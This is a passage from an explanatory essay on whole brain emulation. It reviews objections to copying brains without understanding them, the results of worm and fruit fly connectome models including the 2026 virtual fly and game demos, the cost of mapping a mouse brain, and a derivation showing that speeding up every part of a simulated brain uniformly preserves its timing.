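Byrnes answers that tests like these can reveal a failure without explaining it. Until a simulation reproduces the right behaviour, he says, the builders have a bad model and don't know how to fix it. If an emulated person couldn't concentrate for more than ten minutes, the fault might be a missing receptor, a wrong rule for strengthening synapses, a badly simulated body, or many small errors with no single cause. Even if the emulation passes, the builders don't know how it will behave in untested situations,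 because they don't know what each part is supposed to contribute.

Builders can find a model's errors more easily by testing small pieces. Researchers record the activity of living tissue, scan the same tissue, build a model of it, and compare the model with the recording. If the two differ, they know where to look, even if they have no idea what the tissue is for. This is one reason builders need activity data as well as maps. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, which carries the executive summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, lists recording brain activity as one of three core capabilities, alongside reconstructing the wiring and modelling the brain digitally.

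A model that matches the tissue's rhythm may still have the wrong settings, since circuits with very different settings can produce the same rhythm. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) describes a way to tell such circuits apart by disturbing them. For example, injecting a current into a network of rhythmic cells shifts the timing of their cycles, and the size of the shift reveals connection strengths that can't be inferred from the undisturbed rhythm. Builders could stimulate the tissue and the model in the same way and check whether they respond alike, without knowing why either responds as it does.

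This works best for small samples and for animals. Nobody can stimulate millions of separate points in a living person's brain, and the usual scanning methods cut the brain into slices, so builders can't go back to the original for another recording. For the rest of the brain, they have to rely on what they know about human brains in general, as Koene argues. That part of the objection seems right to me, because without extensive knowledge of normal brain activity, a project would have little chance of turning its first broken model into a working one.

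### Fitting a network to recordings

Some people hope to avoid most of this neuroscience. At a workshop on brain emulation, a group that included the writer Gwern Branwen discussed "lo-fi uploading". They thought building a brain model from the bottom up was far too complex and expensive, and preferred to aim directly for a model that behaves the same way.

Their method is distillation, training one system to reproduce the outputs of another. Enough informative data on a brain's inputs and outputs will indirectly reflect the computations in between, so a neural network trained on the data may recover some of those computations. One participant's plan begins with mice. Researchers would put cameras and sensors on the mice and throughout their enclosure, build a simulated copy of the enclosure, and train a network to control a simulated mouse until it behaves like the real one. A second network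 would learn to predict the first network's parameters from brain scans. Eventually the researchers would combine the two, so that they could use whatever mixture of scans and recordings they had.

*Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, a proposal by Gwern, addresses the problem of working with incomplete brain data from different animals. A single-neuron recording may come from one mouse, the electrical activity of the whole brain from a second, and slices for a connectome from a third. Some regions have hardly any data. Gwern expects that a single huge network trained on everything would learn the well-studied regions and produce nonsense for the others.

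Gwern would therefore divide the model into modules, one for each brain region. Each module would learn to predict the raw data from its region and pass a compressed summary of its state to other modules. Together, the modules must also reproduce whole-brain measurements, such as electrical activity at the scalp, which constrain the modules for regions without detailed data. Researchers could replace individual modules with better biological models as these become available. To copy a particular person, they would start with a model trained on many brains and scan only the regions that best distinguish that person from other people.

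This is only a proposal, and Gwern admits to "furiously handwaving" over how to train the modules on whole-brain measurements. But it answers some of Byrnes's worries. The model could learn the effects of a slow chemical process that nobody had thought of, if the process left some trace in the recordings. Builders could also test the model without a theory, using recordings held back from training.

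Builders tend to need some knowledge of function to choose what to train a model on. Turaga, in *Building a connectome constrained model of the fruit fly visual system*, reports that a model based on measured connections made predictions that agreed with 26 experimental studies. The researchers set its unknown parameters by training it on a visual task, so they had to know roughly what the circuit was for. The participant who proposed the simulated mouse thinks the plan does not strictly require neuroscience, but he concedes that knowing how brains are built would help to choose the network's structure, which he considers key to training it at a reasonable cost.

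A more serious problem is that the recordings contain only what the brain did while somebody was recording. Byrnes gives the example of a childhood kiss. If the person never thought of it during the recordings, a network trained on them can't have the memory. Byrnes also thinks human motivation depends heavily on signals such as pain, hunger and hormone levels, which the brain handles in deep regions that are hard to record from. A network might therefore learn what a person ordinarily says and does but be wrong about what that person wants.

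Critics of emulation research add that such a model might closely resemble a person for 30 seconds at a time but gradually become less human as it learned from experience, because its learning rules would come from machine learning and not from neurons.

By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, a fitted network is a simulation, because it is trained to produce the right outputs and need not have the right internal causes. This would probably disqualify it as a copy of a particular person, unless a detailed scan supplied the missing memories. Engineers who only want a fast worker might not mind. They would have made a useful mind without understanding it, but their method would be much closer to ordinary AI training than to Drexler's photocopier.

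### Would understanding come first?

Even if people could copy a brain without understanding it, they may never do so, because the research might produce the understanding first. Byrnes thinks this is likely. He argues that if a circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and write their own code to do the same thing, however messy the biology. Builders of brain-like AI need only the useful part and can fill any gaps with artificial components. Emulating a person also requires getting the messy parts right and then loading that person's memories into the result. So it would be possible to build AI on the same principles before anyone could emulate a person.

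Byrnes would prefer to be wrong about this. He would like emulations to be impossible to interpret, because people could then run a trustworthy person at high speed but would find it hard to turn that person into something more dangerous. People who understood an emulation could try giving it ten times as many cortical neurons, or replacing its human drives with a single drive to raise a company's share price. He expects any period with emulations but no other brain-like AI to last a couple of years at most.

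In 2026 another critic extended the argument into a general case against emulation research. The ingredients of an emulation vary greatly in difficulty, so researchers will master some long before the rest. They might have an accurate model of a single neuron or a patch of cortex, for example, or at least the tools to make one. AI developers are best placed to exploit such pieces, and would combine them with machine learning to build systems that are powerful but not especially human. The critic therefore thinks that an emulation project which solved anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would do harm, although a complete emulation might be very valuable. Keeping the work secret until it was finished would be nearly impossible.

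The critic concedes that a project could in principle copy a brain and do nothing else. If a scanner could record every atom in a brain and a computer could simulate them all, nobody would produce partial models. But any realistic project would have to build small models, test them and look for shortcuts, and each step would produce something that others could use.

Byrnes accepts much of this, but he makes an exception for mapping. A connectome of the cortex mostly records what the cortex has learned, and reveals much less about how it learns. Researchers already have tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so he doubts that a complete map would add much to their understanding of how it learns. He also thinks mapping is the slow and expensive step. If it were finished early, emulation might follow soon after researchers understood the brain well enough, instead of decades later.

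The 2026 argument also supports Byrnes's side less than it first appears to. In discussion, the critic imagined somebody taking an emulated mouse brain, enlarging its cortex many times and training the result. That person would need the copied cortex and a lot of computing power, but no theory of how the cortex works. AI developers already train networks whose methods they can't explain, even though they can read every internal value. If brain-like AI arrived this way, it would confirm that people can build capable minds from brain parts without understanding how thought is organised.

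There is little evidence so far that discoveries from brain models have been used in AI. The critic's impression is that not much has transferred, because neuroscience is hard and hasn't got very far. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away. By then, AI developed without brain scans may well have reached superintelligence before either kind of brain research does, which is why *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* asks when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence.

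The timing objection is thus a forecast, and it could be correct even if all five premises of the copying argument are true. If Byrnes is right, the first people to run a fast copy of a human brain will know a good deal about how it thinks, whether or not they needed that knowledge to run it.

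## What models of worm and fly brains have shown

Researchers have mapped the whole nervous system of a worm and of a fruit fly, and others have built working models from the maps. These models are the best available test of the idea that engineers can reproduce what a brain does by copying its parts. When a model shows the right behaviour, that behaviour may follow from measurements of the parts, as that idea predicts. But the builders may also have known about the behaviour beforehand and adjusted the model until it appeared, in which case they relied partly on knowing what the circuit does.

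### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, with about 300 neurons in its hermaphrodite form. White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986. The project took 15 years. They traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed electron microscope images. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the diagram shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions. It combines tissue from five worms, including a larva and a male.

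Forty years later, no model reproduces everything the worm does. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but very little about how each one responds. Most of the worm's neurons seem to send graded signals, which can take any strength, and only a few fire all-or-nothing pulses. To measure a neuron's electrical responses precisely, researchers have to dissect an immobilised worm and attach an electrode to the cell. They can do this for only one or a few cells at a time.

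The diagram also leaves out signals that do not pass through synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that carry signals between cells over seconds to hours. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated single neurons with light and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. Signals often spread differently than the wiring would suggest, because some bypassed the synapses. This is strong evidence that nobody can copy a worm from its wiring alone. It weakens Drexler's argument less, because that argument requires builders to get every part right, but it gives them many more parts to measure.

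OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm in software. It combined the wiring diagram with models of ion channels, muscles and the body. Electrode measurements existed for only a few of the channels, so the builders estimated the others from related channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but it cannot sense its own movements because signals pass only from its nervous system to its body. The project still aims to make it follow chemicals to food, seek a preferred temperature and learn.

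BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that builds on OpenWorm, sends signals in both directions. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons, divides each into compartments less than two micrometres long, and uses 14 types of ion channel. The builders matched five neurons to electrode recordings and gave the rest the properties of neurons with similar functions. An optimisation program then adjusted the synapses until the activity of the model's neurons rose and fell together in roughly the same pattern as in living worms. The model moves through a simulated environment in a realistic zigzag and follows a chemical trail.

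Removing the synapses or gap junctions from BAAIWorm impairs its forward movement, so the wiring matters in the model. But the strengths of those connections came from recordings of brain activity, so the model shows only that the worm's wiring is compatible with its activity, not that the activity can be predicted from the wiring. None of the worm simulations in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey includes neuropeptides.

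A third group ignored the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, much as advocates of "lo-fi uploading" would like to do with people. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The group estimated that they would need recordings from about 8,400 worms to predict it for two minutes. The networks predict only neural activity and have no body or senses.

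### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of a female fly's brain with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The researchers did not train the model and adjusted only one number to fit what flies do.

Every neuron in the model follows the same rule. Its voltage, v, rests at −52 millivolts and drifts back to that level when nothing happens. Incoming signals add to a second quantity, g, which pushes the voltage up or down and then fades:

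dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

V_rest is the resting voltage. T, which is 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage responds, and τ, which is 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly the input fades. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest, and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, g jumps in every neuron on the receiving end:

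g → g ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 millivolts

With these values, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at the same moment.

The map gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. Whether a connection is positive or negative depends on the neurotransmitter, which other researchers had predicted for each synapse from the microscope images. Shiu and colleagues treated neurons that mainly release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory. They treated all the others as excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin, although these chemicals often act as neuromodulators.

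Nearly all the other values came from earlier models of fly neurons and electrical recordings. The exception was the strength of a single synapse, 0.275 millivolts. The team chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 would fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

So it is no surprise that stimulating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire. But when the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 models, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring. The model also did well on details the tuning had not fixed. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight could make MN9 fire.

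Some of its predictions were new. Researchers had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, though not enough to overcome a strong sugar signal. Shiu and colleagues then activated the same neurons with light in living flies. The flies extended their proboscises less often to weak sugar solution, but still responded to strong solution.

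Grooming is a more independent test, because the team had tuned the model on feeding. Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there detect a disturbance. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to a cell called aBN1, which helps to trigger grooming. One group makes 103 synapses with aBN1 and the other makes 78. In the model, only the group with 103 synapses strongly excited aBN1, and recordings from living flies showed the same. A person looking at the map might have expected both groups to excite it. The group with 78 synapses also excites three other neurons that inhibit aBN1, which may explain the difference, but nobody has yet tested this in flies. The team got the two groups' effects right by simulating the wiring, without a theory of grooming.

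### What "91% accurate" measures

Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiments. These predictions are about particular cells and reflexes, such as whether a type of neuron responds to water or whether silencing it makes a fly less likely to extend its proboscis. The figure does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour or brain activity the model reproduces. The team doubts that the model's absolute firing rates are accurate.

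Many of the predictions come from one experiment, in which the team activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model was right about 101 of them, or 95%. But only 14 types had any effect in real flies, so guessing "no effect" every time would have been right for 92, or 87%. Better evidence of the model's value is that it predicted an effect for 11 types, and 10 of them had one. Without this experiment, the model's overall accuracy falls to 84%.

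The model's failures are informative too. In living flies, activating a type of neuron called Phantom triggers feeding, but in the model it does nothing. Phantom probably works by silencing a neuron that inhibits another. No neuron in the model fires unless something stimulates it, so Phantom has nothing to silence. The model also fails to predict the importance of another type, called Usnea. The team suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, so they reduced the activity of a gene it needs to make them. The flies then behaved as if Usnea had been switched off.

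Both failures seem to come from missing knowledge of components. Researchers could add background firing and neuropeptides to the model without a theory of feeding. But they noticed the faults only because earlier experiments had shown what Phantom and Usnea do in living flies. Koene thinks builders need this kind of functional knowledge for testing.

The model is not very sensitive to its one adjustable number. Accuracy stayed at 85% or above when the team raised or lowered that number by 30% and adjusted the strength of the sensory input to compensate. The model is much more sensitive to the assumption that glutamate, which can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, is inhibitory. When the team kept the whole wiring map but treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false positive rate in the proboscis experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

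### A virtual fly with ready-made legs

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a video of a simulated fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. The company claimed publicly that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body, as The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Its own technical description, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more cautiously describes the fly as a work in progress that combines existing models of the brain and body.

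The virtual fly's brain is essentially the model Shiu and colleagues built, and Shiu also worked on the virtual fly. Its body is NeuroMechFly, a published physics simulation with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, calculates the brain's response, and uses a few of the brain's output neurons to steer the body.

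The wiring determines some of the fly's behaviour. Virtual dust stimulates touch neurons in the antennae, and activity spreads through the model's connections to neurons that trigger grooming. Sugar on the legs or proboscis activates the feeding circuit in a similar way. Shiu and colleagues had already tested both reflexes without a simulated body.

The fly's leg movements come from a controller that engineers had already trained to imitate the walking of real flies, not from the wiring. Three types of output neuron adjust this controller: DNa01 and DNa02 turn the fly, and oDN1 sets its forward speed. Grooming also relies on a controller that converts a simple command into joint movements. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine.

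The wiring also doesn't determine how strongly a given neuron should turn the fly, so the team chose such settings by hand. They also connected a separate model of the fly's visual system, but describe its activity as "decorative" because it has little effect on what the virtual fly does. In a real fly, over 1,000 neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, but the virtual fly uses only a handful of them.

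The only learning took place beforehand, when researchers trained the controllers and the visual model. The brain model does not change with experience. The team says that hormones and internal states such as hunger are also largely missing, and that the demonstration does not prove that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

The simulated fly may not even "decide" to walk. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes a hobbyist's attempt to reproduce the demonstration. The hobbyist first thought the taste of sugar was making the fly walk, and later concluded that the team was directly stimulating a neuron that commands forward walking. This is one outsider's reconstruction, but the company's account does not explain what activates the forward-walking neurons.

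The announcement also made the brain model sound better tested than it is. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* republished a version claiming that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". That number probably comes from the experiment on 106 types of neuron, which measured whether flies moved their proboscises.

Realistic movement is weak evidence that a copied brain is controlling the body. In 2026 a group of neuroscientists showed this by connecting a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They linked the fly's sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked very much like a fly. Worms have no legs, so their wiring can't encode how to walk on six, and all the learning took place in the added network. Eon's fly is more meaningful because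 its dust and sugar act on the correct neurons, but we can learn little about its brain from its smooth walk.

### The male fly plays Doom

Eon's brain map stops at the neck, which seriously limits it as a model of movement, because the neurons that drive a fly's legs and wings are in its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across brain and cord connectome* presents a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord together. It reports that sensory cells in a part of the body have the most influence over the motor neurons of that part, which creates many local feedback loops, and that longer circuits link these loops. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* says that the map, which appeared in Nature in June 2026, challenges the idea of centralised control. If so, the trained controllers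 in Eon's fly replace circuits that do much of the work of controlling movement in a real fly.

Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) then published the map of the male fly's central nervous system in September, in the Cell paper *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The map covers both the brain and the nerve cord. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) count 125 million connections among its neurons.

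Within days, programmers had connected models based on the map to video games. Alex Wormuth's version of Doom turns each frame of the game into signals for the fly's light-sensing neurons. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) lists 3,335 neurons that respond to brightness and 811 that respond to colour. The program then translates the network's activity into turning, moving and shooting.

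Wormuth's program is designed to learn. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections in a part of the brain that flies use for memory. According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, Wormuth warned that there was no evidence that the model learned to survive longer, and an earlier version had failed tests of conditioning. Infobae reported that the character still could not survive after thousands of rounds. In a similar demonstration with Super Mario 64, Mario jumped about and repeatedly hit a wall.

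The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked into these projects after seeing a video of a fly apparently playing Beat Saber, a rhythm game. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he concluded that most of those with available source code do not demonstrate a full loop, in which the senses drive the brain, the brain moves the body, and the movement changes what the senses detect. For a demonstration to be about the fly, the fly's own wiring must turn what it senses into movement.

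The Beat Saber player fails this test because its maker overtrained it on one track, so it makes little use of what it sees and can't play other tracks. Some projects train a flexible program on top of the fly's network, but that program can learn the game without the network. Others use backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, to adjust the fly's own connections until the output is right. Mineault says the connectome is irrelevant in both cases. He still considers a full loop through an intact connectome a research problem.

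Some hobbyists have tried to feed a body's movements back into the simulated brain. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of the male fly that takes input from a webcam and drives a small walking machine. Motion sensors on the machine send signals to the simulated neurons that sense balance and leg position. The maker notes that the Doom and Mario programs lack this feedback. Adding it is an improvement, but the machine walks in its own mechanical way, and the page gives no evidence that its behaviour resembles a fly's.

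### How far these models are from an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten properties. No model scored highly on all of them, and some properties were missing from every model. Their verdict carries some weight because Shiu is one of the report's authors. Their minimum standard for an emulation, described earlier, shows what his team's model lacks:

| Property | Minimum for an emulation | The 2024 fly model |
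|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Complete and verified | Proofread brain map, without gap junctions |
| Extent | Roughly the whole body | Brain only |
| Cell types | Diverse | Excitatory or inhibitory |
| Plasticity | Connections grow and disappear | None |
| Neurons | Several compartments | A single point |
| Neuromodulation | Several interacting systems | None |
| Timing | Microseconds or faster | Fast enough to follow individual pulses, but not the faster processes inside cells |

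The male fly's map adds the nerve cord, but the other gaps remain. Zanichelli and colleagues also note that, as of September 2025, nobody had run a model of the whole fly brain with every neuron at least as active as it is at rest. Phantom's failure shows why this matters.

They consider it an unsolved problem to work out what neurons do from their structure. Recordings would help, but no method yet captures the individual pulses of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. They therefore recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same worms, fish and flies to learn the general rules that connect structure to function. Researchers could then apply these rules to larger brains that they can map but can't fully record.

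The young zebrafish is a good candidate because it is transparent and has only about 100,000 neurons. Januszewski and Jain say their team has released a preliminary dataset with both the wiring and activity of one fish's brain. They also expect a fully proofread zebrafish map and are working towards a map of part of a mouse brain.

### The cost of a mouse

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, more than 400 times as many as the male fly's nervous system. Researchers have mapped one cubic millimetre of it, about 0.2% of the whole. Before mapping that piece, they recorded the activity of roughly 75,000 of its neurons in 14 sessions over six days. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain. Modellers of mouse circuits still have to infer much of the wiring from statistical rules, and nobody has come close to a working emulation.

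Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm diagram cost about $16,500 per neuron, in 2025 money, and that recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. At the zebrafish price, a whole mouse brain would cost about $7 billion. The cost could be higher, because mouse neurons are large and their complicated shapes take longer to proofread. It could also fall a lot, since AI has already reduced some of the most important reconstruction errors at least tenfold.

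Storage adds to the cost. Images of a whole mouse brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would take up about one exabyte (a million terabytes), although recent methods can compress such data by a factor of up to 128. A human brain would need at least 2,000 times as much storage as a mouse brain.

Even if researchers finished the map, they would have recorded only a small part of the mouse's brain activity. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons in the cortex and sample them twice a second, too slowly to catch individual pulses. Anyone building an emulation would have to infer how most of the other neurons behave.

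The fly may also be an unusually favourable case. Mineault notes that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that wiring largely determines what their circuits do, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. Rules that predict a fly's feeding reflex may therefore reveal much less about a particular mouse.

### How much the builders had to know

The fly model is evidence for the copying argument. Shiu and colleagues had no theory of how a fly chooses to eat or groom, but their wiring map and simple rules produced correct and sometimes unexpected predictions. They did need to know which neurons detect sugar, which one lifts the proboscis, and roughly how strongly the proboscis neuron should respond to the sugar neurons. This functional knowledge is much less than an explanation of how the fly's brain is organised.

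Builders have relied on more knowledge of what a circuit does when reproducing more complicated activity. The fly vision model described earlier represents about 45,000 neurons, and its builders set 734 free parameters by training it to detect movement in film clips. The wiring still mattered, since the model performed badly when they gave its synapses the wrong signs. The training used knowledge of the circuit's purpose in place of measurements nobody had made.

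The evidence therefore suggests that copying a brain without a theory of how it is organised can reproduce some short reflexes, in a model that starts with no neurons firing and responds for about a second. It doesn't yet extend to behaviour that depends on hunger, memory or learning. Nobody has shown that any of these models can learn from experience using the animal's own learning rules, and an emulated person would need that kind of learning to remember a conversation.

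## Speeding up every part by the same factor

Suppose builders overcome these problems and make a copy that behaves like the original brain at normal speed. To get a fast mind, they still need the copy to behave the same way when its parts run faster. In 2012 the biologist PZ Myers, who has studied zebrafish brains, argued that it would not, because a brain's parts differ too much in their timing.

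### Turning the dial up to 11

Myers was attacking a short passage about why machine minds might be fast. According to *Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* (2013), an online reply to Myers, the passage comes from *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They point out that human physiology limits axon signals to 75 metres per second, whereas a mind in software could move to faster hardware and so process information more quickly. Muehlhauser had invited comments on the chapter in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* before it came out in a Springer volume. Myers found it through a blog post by the writer Chris Hallquist.

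Myers asked how anyone could speed up the computation "without disrupting the interactions between all of the subunits". Axons differ in how signals spread along them, and synapses differ in what they release and how the receiving cells respond. Synapses weaken with heavy use and then recover. A cell's response can depend on what happened to it earlier. Some connections grow stronger or weaker depending on the exact timing of the signals passing through them, and some cells respond to the difference in timing between two inputs. Myers thought his opponents were ignoring these details and treating speed as a single setting they could turn up.

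Brains do depend on timing in all these ways. Barn owls, for example, find mice in the dark partly by comparing when a sound reaches each ear, a difference of far less than a millisecond. But Myers's conclusion follows only if speeding up every process by the same factor upsets these timing relations, which we can work out.

### What the equations require

Let x(t) again stand for the complete state of a brain, including every voltage, chemical concentration and synaptic strength, and let u(t) stand for its inputs from the body and the outside world. Signals take time to travel, so what happens now depends partly on the state of the brain a short time ago. If d is that delay, then the brain changes according to some rule f:

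dx/dt = f(x(t), x(t − d), u(t))

A real brain has a great many different delays, but they all behave in the same way in what follows, so one is enough.

Now imagine a copy, y, that goes through the same states k times faster, so that y(t) = x(kt). If k = 1,000, the copy takes one second to reach the state that the original reaches after 1,000 seconds. The chain rule gives its rate of change:

dy/dt = k · f(x(kt), x(kt − d), u(kt))

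The delayed state, x(kt − d), is the same as x(k(t − d/k)), which is y(t − d/k). So the copy obeys

dy/dt = k · f(y(t), y(t − d/k), u(kt))

The copy uses the same rule f as the original, but every rate is k times higher, every delay is k times shorter, and the inputs arrive k times faster. If the copy also starts from the matching state, with the matching signals already in transit, it will go through exactly the same sequence of states as the original.

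When commenters challenged Myers, he replied that there could be no slider labelled "speed", because the brain is nonlinear (its responses are not proportional to its inputs) and its parameters do not all scale in the same way. But the derivation does not require f to be linear or simple. Myers is right that the parameters scale differently, but the equations show how to change each one.

The fly brain model that Shiu and colleagues built is a convenient example, because it has so few parameters:

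| Quantity in the fly model | Normal speed | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Time constant of the voltage | 20 milliseconds | 20 microseconds |
| Time constant of the input | 5 milliseconds | 5 microseconds |
| Pause after firing | 2.2 milliseconds | 2.2 microseconds |
| Delay between neurons | 1.8 milliseconds | 1.8 microseconds |
| Firing rate of a stimulated sugar neuron | 100 per second | 100,000 per second |
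| Voltage at which a neuron fires | −45 millivolts | −45 millivolts |
| Strength of one synapse | 0.275 millivolts | 0.275 millivolts |

The voltages stay the same because they are neither times nor rates.

The same is true of the processes on Myers's list. For example, how tired a synapse gets depends on how many signals it receives in the time it needs to recover. If it recovers in half a second and receives 20 signals a second, ten arrive during each recovery. At k = 1,000, it recovers in half a millisecond and receives 20,000 signals a second, so ten still arrive during each recovery.

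For learning that depends on timing, modellers often make the change in a synapse proportional to e^(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the gap between the two neurons' pulses and τ is how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows. With a gap of 10 milliseconds and a τ of 20 milliseconds, the result is about 0.61. The speed-up divides both times by 1,000, so their ratio stays the same and the same pair of pulses changes the synapse by the same amount. The length constants of axons, which Myers also mentioned, are the distances over which signals fade, so a change of speed does not affect them.

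How noise should be scaled depends on how the model represents it. If it is a continuous stream of random pushes, its strength must rise by the square root of k, or about 32 times at k = 1,000, because the pushes partly cancel one another out. At the same speed-up, a synapse that fails to respond to one signal in three should still fail one time in three, but an ion channel that opens at random ten times a second must open 10,000 times a second. A noisy copy won't repeat the original's history exactly, but Sandberg and Bostrom's weaker standard for an emulation doesn't require that.

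### Two pulses that have to meet

Suppose a cell fires only if two pulses reach it within a millisecond of each other. One pulse leaves its neuron at time zero and takes 8 milliseconds to arrive. The other leaves a different neuron 3 milliseconds later, but its axon delays it by only 5 milliseconds. Both arrive at 8 milliseconds, so the cell fires.

| | Normal speed | Everything 1,000 times faster | Only the axons 1,000 times faster |
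|---|---|---|---|
| Departure of the early pulse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Departure of the late pulse | 3 milliseconds | 3 microseconds | 3 milliseconds |
| Arrival of the early pulse | 8 milliseconds | 8 microseconds | 0.008 milliseconds |
| Arrival of the late pulse | 8 milliseconds | 8 microseconds | 3.005 milliseconds |
| Gap on arrival | 0 | 0 | 2.997 milliseconds |
| Longest gap the cell accepts | 1 millisecond | 1 microsecond | 1 millisecond |
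| Does the cell fire? | Yes | Yes | No |

The pulses still meet if everything speeds up together, but if only the axons speed up, the pulses miss each other by about 3 milliseconds, roughly the original gap between their departures. The long delay on the first axon used to make up for that gap, and now hardly any delay remains. So Myers was right that making a circuit's axons faster could ruin it, but running a program on a faster computer speeds up every part of the simulated circuit together.

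### Time inside a program

A program that simulates a brain stores the simulated time as a number. At each step it calculates the brain's next state and adds, say, 0.1 milliseconds to that number. If the computer takes 12 milliseconds per step, the simulation runs 120 times slower than a real brain. If it takes 0.1 microseconds, the simulation runs 1,000 times faster. Because all the delays are in simulated time, the two pulses reach the cell at 8 milliseconds on the program's clock in both cases, and the programmers don't have to adjust any rates or delays by hand.

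Slow simulations already rely on this. The human-scale model at Fudan University ran at 1/120 of real-time speed, which is a uniform speed-up with k = 1/120. If changing a simulation's speed upset the timing of its parts, slowing it down would do as much harm as speeding it up, and every result from a slow brain model would be suspect. Modellers have many worries about their results, but they don't worry that running a model slowly distorts them.

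A commenter called Andrew G. pointed out in reply to Myers that the interactions between the parts are also inside the simulation, so they speed up along with everything else. He added that holding a simulation to real time is harder than letting it run as fast as the computer allows.

Marcus Ranum, another commenter, defended the objection with the example of a simulated V-8 engine. He argued that an accurate model of the engine should blow up if it runs for long at 10,000 revolutions per minute, because the simulated oil can no longer protect the bearings. Andrew G. replied that running a simulation of an engine ten times faster is not the same as simulating an engine that turns ten times faster. If the simulated engine turns 1,000 times in each simulated minute, its oil stays at the normal temperature for that speed, however quickly the computer simulates that minute. Ranum then withdrew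 the objection.

He had offered a better example earlier in the discussion. In the early 1980s, he had helped move the core of a Unix operating system to faster hardware. Such a system may be written to expect a disk drive to be ready after a certain number of processor clock ticks. On a faster processor, the drive isn't ready by then, and the system can miss its signal. Some early computer games similarly relied on the processor's speed to time movement, so they ran too fast to play on later machines.

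*Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* therefore slightly overstates its case when it claims that a change of speed has no effect on software unless programmers write special code to react to it. But in both examples the trouble comes from something outside the program that did not speed up with it, a disk drive in one and a human player in the other. If the disk drive had also been simulated, it would have sped up too.

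Programmers could still get the timing wrong when many processors share the work. If each processor ran as fast as it could, one might have simulated 50 milliseconds of brain activity while its neighbour was still at 40, and the neighbour's signals would arrive too late. Programmers usually prevent this by making the processors wait for one another at regular intervals. In the fly model, no neuron can affect another in less than 1.8 milliseconds, so each processor can calculate 1.8 milliseconds of activity at a time by itself, then exchange signals with the others. To set this up, programmers need to know the shortest delay in the model, but not what any of the signals are for.

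They also have to avoid making the program finish sooner by taking bigger time steps. With steps of 5 milliseconds, two pulses that arrive 3 milliseconds apart may fall into the same step, and the program can no longer determine whether the receiving cell should fire. This cruder model might no longer behave like the brain. A true speed-up does the same calculations in less time, so it depends on better hardware.

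Some current plans for emulation depend on this kind of speed-up. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue about a proposal to copy the brains of AI safety researchers and then "simply" run them faster. "Simply" is a fair description if you already have a working software copy and a fast enough computer, but getting those is the hard part.

### Inputs at the right speed

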